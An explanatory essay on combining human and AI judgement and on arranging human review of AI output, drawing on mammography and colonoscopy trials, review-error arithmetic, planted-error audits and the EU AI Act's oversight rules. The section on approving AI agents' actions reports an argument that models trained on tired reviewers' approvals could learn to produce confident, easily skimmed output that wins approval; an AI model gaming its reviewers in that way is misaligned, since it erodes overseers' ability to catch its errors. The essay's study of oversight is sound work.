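An organisation can give humans and an AI the cases each handles better, instead of having both judge every case. Suppose half of all cases are routine and the rest are unusual. Humans are right about 65% of the routine cases and 95% of the unusual ones, while the AI is right about 95% and 75%. Overall, the humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, as before. If the AI takes the routine cases and humans take the rest, accuracy rises to 95%. If one case in ten of each type is misassigned, accuracy is still 92.5%. But a gain this large requires somebody to tell the two types of case apart in advance, and the strengths of the humans and the AI have to differ this much.

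The largest trial of dividing work between humans and AI took place in Swedish breast screening. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

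| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists in the AI group had a higher detection rate but raised no more false alarms, so the improvement did not come from flagging mammograms more readily. They also did 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If every reading counts equally, only about one mammogram in nine had a second reader. The radiologists therefore spent far less time on images that were probably normal.

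The detection percentages are the cancers found at screening divided by those found at screening or before the next one, so they leave out cancers that nobody had yet discovered. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, a difference of 1.4. But the number of cancers that appeared between screenings was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI, and that difference could be chance. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra cancers found with AI must have had undiscovered counterparts in the other group. The true difference in detection may therefore be larger than 6.7 points, but some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to do harm before the next screening, or ever.

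The trial shows augmentation on a large scale, with real patients and working radiologists. It cannot show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers limited evidence about AI alone. The same review reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than the standard two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both methods counted as no worse than standard reading at finding cancer, since even the 2% shortfall was small enough. A full comparison also needs recall rates, because any reader can find more cancers by recalling more women.

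### When the human's share should shrink

If AI keeps improving and humans do not, the best weight for the human's estimate falls. Suppose a doctor's estimates have no bias and a noise of 10, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI also has a noise of 10, each should get half the weight. When the AI's noise falls to 5, the doctor's best weight is 20%, and when it falls to 2, about 4%. In both of these later cases, a plain average would do worse than the AI alone. If the errors are correlated, the human's weight falls faster and reaches zero when the correlation equals the AI's noise divided by the human's. A doctor with twice the AI's noise therefore adds nothing to the estimate if their errors correlate at 0.5.

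The hybrid confirmation tree has a similar limit. When the humans are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, it beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. Shared errors lower this limit, and in the example with misleading cases, the AI was already above it with an accuracy of 85%.

Information that the AI lacks can justify keeping the human. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a rare disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed the patient and suspects the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both suspect it and they used different evidence, the probability is 83%. If they used the same evidence, it is still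 6.5%.

The model of Amin and colleagues also shows why some private information may not be enough. In a simplified version, evidence comes in separate, equally informative pieces. A doctor has ten pieces, eight of which are also in the AI's data. She weights the AI's answer according to its accuracy but counts the shared evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did. The table shows the mean squared error, scaled so that the doctor alone scores 100.

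| Pieces of evidence the AI uses | AI alone | Doctor who counts shared evidence twice | Doctor who counts it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 | 105 | 100 |
| 12 | 83 | 79 | 71 |
| 20 | 50 | 51 | 45 |

With the weakest AI, the doctor does slightly worse than she does alone. With the middle one, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone. With the strongest, the hospital would do better to use the AI alone, even though the doctor still knows two things that the AI does not. If she stopped counting the shared evidence twice, she would improve on the AI's judgement whichever of them she used.

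Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This holds if the AI gradually takes in most of what the human knows. If the AI's data included only four of the doctor's ten pieces of evidence, she would improve on the AI no matter how much other evidence it had, even while counting those four twice. Her contribution would become very small as the AI's other evidence grew.

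A hospital can check whether its doctors have useful private information by comparing patients to whom the AI gave the same score. If the patients the doctors thought were sicker did turn out to be sicker, the doctors had information that the AI lacked. Staff can sometimes add this information to the patient's notes, as with the drug reaction that only one of two doctors remembered. The AI can then use it too, and it is no longer a reason to get a separate human opinion. How a patient moves or answers a question is harder to record, though new sensors may capture some of this.

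Even where the law leaves the choice open, rare errors matter as well as average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a human who slightly lowers average performance can be worth keeping if they prevent rare and very damaging errors. A hospital that keeps doctors for this reason should measure how many such errors they catch.

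## Arranging human review of AI in high-stakes work

Doctors who review an AI system's output find it hard to catch its rare errors because nearly everything they check is correct. They can work for hours without finding a mistake, which makes them more likely to miss the next one.

### Why a mostly correct system is hard to check

People's attention falls when they monitor something for a long time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Most reviewing is more varied, so reviewers' attention may fall more slowly.

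People also miss rare targets more often than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if her ability to detect them is unchanged, because it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for something unlikely. Suppose she has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and sets her criterion to make as few mistakes as possible. She will catch 84% of the errors if half of the AI's outputs are wrong, but only 17% if 2% are wrong. In the second case, a reviewer who only needs to be 95% sure that an output is right has no reason to open the file, because 98% of the outputs are right.

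AI assistance can also make people worse at finding what the AI misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result matters because human reviewers are supposed to catch the cancers that the AI misses.

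People tend to rely on AI more as they use it. In experiments reported in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), lay people accepted more wrong recommendations after repeated use of an AI system and when decisions were difficult. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports similar results from his own research. Systems that gave direct answers encouraged reliance, and people who had come to rely on them later missed even obvious errors.

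AI also increases the amount of work to check. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions. If a system quadruples the number of reports and the staff stays the same, a four-minute check has to be done in one. Like the hurried police officer, a reviewer with less time gathers less evidence and relies more on what she expects. Because she expects the AI to be right, she is more likely to approve its work when she is rushed.

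### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but also overturns 3% of the correct outputs.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 20 | 8 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 29 |
| Total errors | 20 | 37 |

Review removes 12 errors and adds about 29. The reviewer has some skill, since she is twenty times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so most of the outputs she overturns are correct.

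With these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. A reviewer who improved the results of one version of a system can therefore worsen those of a more accurate version.

The count gives all errors equal weight. If missing an AI error does more than about 2.5 times the harm of wrongly overturning a correct output, the review is still worthwhile. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer may well be that much worse than a needless recall.

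The reviewer could also overturn outputs less readily. With the same sensitivity and the criterion that minimises total errors, she would catch four or five of the 20 AI errors and wrongly overturn about two correct outputs. Total errors would fall to about 17, a small improvement for checking 1,000 cases.

A second opinion on disputed cases would help more. The original reviewer objects to about 41 outputs. If a second person who is right 80% of the time decides those cases, they uphold about 10 of the 12 corrections but only 6 of the 29 wrong overturns, and the total falls to about 16. As with the hybrid confirmation tree, the gain is smaller if the same cases mislead both people.

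### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Noise* recommends routines it calls decision hygiene. Like handwashing, they prevent errors without anybody knowing which ones. One routine is to have people form their judgements independently. In a review, this means the reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's answer.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion is meant to reduce the bias they would otherwise pick up from it. It doesn't reduce the reviewers' own noise, and a team that judges first will probably disagree with each other more than a team that has seen the same suggestion. In X-ray reading, people who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with it more, which suggests that the order matters.

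But recording a view first does not protect people who know little about the subject. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could check a language model's answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was mostly but not always right. In one study, 106 freelancers first estimated the answer themselves, then read the AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

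The freelancers finished with about 74% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer reached 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 freelancers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, although misleading web pages could have had the same effect. The freelancers moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so their research had some value.

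In another of the team's studies, with 192 people, some participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the AI. They did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, but not clearly better overall.

The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before the AI can help. People also tend to defend an answer once they have given it, even against correct advice. Zhang's interviews and tests with airline pilots suggest a compromise for decisions such as where to divert a flight. The AI helps with each step as the pilot works through the options, and gives a recommendation only near the end.

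### Scoring the parts of a case separately

Decision hygiene also includes dividing a case into parts and scoring each one before forming an overall view. A scale with agreed examples for each score reduces level noise because harsh and generous judges have to use the same standard. Fixing the list of parts and their weights reduces pattern noise because nobody can give one feature far more weight than their colleagues do.

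The method works fully only if the scores are separate. Suppose the overall score is the average of four parts, each scored with a noise of 4. If the errors are independent, the noise of the average is 2. If a good first impression influences all the scores so that their errors correlate at 0.5, the noise is about 3.2.

Most of the supporting evidence, such as the Apgar score and Dawes's example of Hodgkin's disease, comes from work without AI. The Norwegian grant reviewers who had to examine applications in depth disagreed only slightly less than the others, and funders had not assigned them to do so at random.

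Scoring the parts of a judgement separately takes longer, and the list of parts can leave out the one fact that matters in an unusual case. Separate scoring also doesn't correct a bias built into the list or its weights. But it may make AI review more efficient, because if the AI scores the same parts, the reviewer can concentrate on those where their scores differ instead of comparing overall verdicts.

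### Coarser advice

An organisation can also give experts less detailed AI advice, to reduce the errors they make when combining an AI's score with their own view. These errors can add bias if everyone gives the score too little weight, and noise if people weight it differently. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 150 loan specialists approved or rejected simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's score for each applicant, and some saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

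Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. A loan officer who has a slight doubt and gives the estimate too little weight rejects the application. If the officer sees only that the chance is "above 50%", the applicant could be at 95% as well as at 60%, so the officer has a stronger reason to approve than the 60% estimate would give.

With a threshold of 50%, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

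The experiment favoured this method, however, because the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI already used, so anything that made them follow the AI more closely would have improved their decisions. An expert with useful private information needs to know whether the AI is nearly certain or almost undecided, and a yes-or-no message doesn't include this. Even with the best threshold, the specialists were about 6 points less accurate than a person who made perfect use of the evidence, which here meant following the AI. People also varied in how much they used the AI, so some noise remained. Men and women did equally well without the AI, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much with it.

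Developers more often add an explanation of the AI's answer. Zhang found that one common type, which shows the features that influenced the AI, reduced over-reliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. Checking an explanation often requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

### Limits on workload and shift length

Limits on hours and caseloads are meant to reduce occasion noise and the bias towards approval that comes with haste. There is clear evidence that lost sleep does harm, but it is disputed whether a few hours of ordinary decisions do. An organisation therefore has better grounds for protecting rest between shifts than for assuming that every afternoon decision is worse. The case for breaks within a shift is stronger when the work is monotonous monitoring.

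Limiting reviewers' hours does little if there is no limit on the number of cases they must clear in that time. Checking 1,000 outputs at four minutes each takes about 67 hours, which requires ten people if each has seven hours for checking. At one minute each, three people can do it. A manager who has bought AI to save money will be reluctant to pay seven more salaries for the longer check.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also suggest moving reviewers between tasks and removing targets that reward speed. These sensible proposals draw on earlier research on automation, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people reviewing AI.

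### Known and repeated cases

None of these measures shows whether a particular reviewer is catching errors. To find out, an organisation can slip cases with known answers into the normal queue. It can also repeat old cases, as in a noise audit, to measure occasion noise. If the reviewer sees the same AI output both times, a repeat also shows how consistently she overrides it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. The organisation also needs to include outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In the earlier example, the reviewer's 3% rate of wrong overturns did more damage than the 40% of AI errors she missed.

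The measurements need many cases. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 370 planted errors. Results for a whole team are therefore more reliable than a monthly score for each person.

Planting errors also changes the task. Adding 50 errors to the 1,000 outputs raises the proportion of errors from 2% to nearly 7%, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is useful while the planting continues, but the test may overstate how well reviewers do without planted cases. Somebody also has to withdraw each planted error before it affects a patient or customer.

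Measurements across many cases can reveal a bias that individual reviewers cannot see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a warning system called the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not easily notice the cases it missed.

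An organisation can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of fading attention, though it could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may try to improve the measurement instead of the decision. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers see quick approvals as careless can leave the file open for longer.

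### Testing people and AI together

Before using a system, an organisation can test the people and the AI together, with both good and bad AI output. This tests for the bias that spreads when everyone follows the same wrong answer, and shows how people differ in overriding the AI. The experiments with nurses and mammogram readers showed that an average score is not enough.

A test of human reviewers needs to include correct AI answers, false alerts and silent misses. The eye-tracking study suggests that silent misses deserve as much attention as false alerts. Tests usually contain far more AI errors than daily work does, so the organisation should record people's performance separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong, then weight the results by the AI's actual error rate.

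Training is a cheaper alternative, but it may not be enough. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six cases using a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions that half of the physicians received for three of the cases, and this half reasoned less accurately than the other half. All the physicians had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

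Joint tests are expensive because they need experts' time and a stock of cases with reliable answers, and a new version of the AI may require a new test. Spatola also recommends testing people after they have used a system repeatedly. A test on the first day would miss any reliance that builds up later.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Someone who reviews AI output all day gets less practice at the task itself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI.

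The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

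*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the differences between the patients in the two periods among the objections to the study. However, the later group contained more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and this difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, though this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

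A heavier workload is a more serious rival explanation. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so they may have given each one less attention. The study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the original 28.4%. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, one would expect the assisted examinations to match or exceed the earlier rate, so something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

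A larger study in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because those with the lowest detection rates did few of the later examinations. The increase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

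Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work. Any loss might be a temporary habit that fades once the AI is gone. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some lasting loss either, because the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% within the margin of error. The study left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. It also had no comparison group that never used AI, so improvement from ordinary practice over the months could have hidden a decline.

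*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect of AI use on people's unaided decisions as how well they decide without AI after a period of using it, minus how well they would have decided at that time if they had never used it. A negative result means a loss of skill. To estimate this properly, researchers need to randomly assign some people to work without AI throughout, then test everyone without it, which neither colonoscopy study did.

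Evidence from other tasks is mixed too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

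Regular work without AI is a reasonable precaution against losing skills, much as airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to stay in practice. The possible harm depends on the job. Radiologists can practise on old scans without affecting anyone, but a patient who has a colonoscopy without AI may lose whatever benefit the software brings.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a series of steps on its own, such as editing files or making payments, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent this way weakens the user's ability to supervise it.

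They argue that the user has to follow the agent's plan, its actions and their possible consequences, all of which can change faster than a person can read. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes automatic tests. They also do less of the underlying work and become less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more.

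Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make later systems worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will reward whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers tend to err towards approval, so their mistakes would not average out, and a model could learn them as a bias.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to assess, while an agent acts and asks for permission as it goes. Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that reading them takes attention that is already in short supply.

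The paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Its claim about fading skills goes further than the colonoscopy evidence supports, and it does not test the possible effect on training. Its argument about careless approval is stronger because it doesn't depend on any lasting loss. A reviewer who recovers fully overnight can still approve a harmful payment at the end of a long session. Some of the paper's remedies would reduce the number of approval requests, for example by fixing in advance what the agent may do alone, grouping related actions for review and leaving checks that need no judgement to software.

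### What the EU rule requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, known as automation bias.

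An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since planted errors still misled the physicians in the training trial after 20 hours of learning about AI. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many errors a reviewer may miss or how many correct outputs they may overturn. The reviewer in the example with 1,000 cases could have the training and authority to override the AI and still nearly double the number of errors. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match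 before anyone acts on it.

Spatola sees a similar gap in American rules, which increasingly require government agencies to have a human review AI output. He argues that requiring a person to be present does not ensure that they exercise judgement, and recommends checking whether reviewers have enough time to scrutinise the output and can detect its failures.

### Accountability

Human review can be justified even if it does not reduce the total number of errors. Someone who loses a benefit or stays in prison because of an AI system's output can reasonably want a person to hear their side, give reasons and change the decision if it is wrong. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but the people it still harmed would need someone to appeal to. But review is not justified if it adds too many errors, because people whose correct outcomes a reviewer overturns also have a complaint.

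The objection is that the reviewer may take the blame without having real control. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has one minute for each scan, and whose manager questions every override, is formally responsible for decisions that the AI has in effect made.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that cite the use of AI as a possible factor. The review supports a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The record could protect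 a careful doctor and help a patient challenge the decision, but writing it leaves less time to check the advice.

The objection is strongest against routine approval of every output. Accountability can also work through appeals. Suppose that half of the 20 people with wrong outcomes in the earlier example appeal, along with 5% of the other 980. The reviewer then has 59 cases instead of 1,000, and about one in six is an AI error. Even if she corrects and introduces errors at the same rates as before, she corrects six and adds one or two, so the total falls from 20 to between 15 and 16. She could also spend about seventeen times as long on each case without working more hours.

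Appeals work only when people can tell that something may be wrong and have a reason to complain. A patient whose cancer the software missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and a borrower who wrongly received a loan is unlikely to report it. For these cases, the organisation has to look for errors itself, by using cases with known answers and checking later outcomes. The managers who chose the system and set the caseload should bear most of the responsibility for the results, since they control how much time reviewers have.
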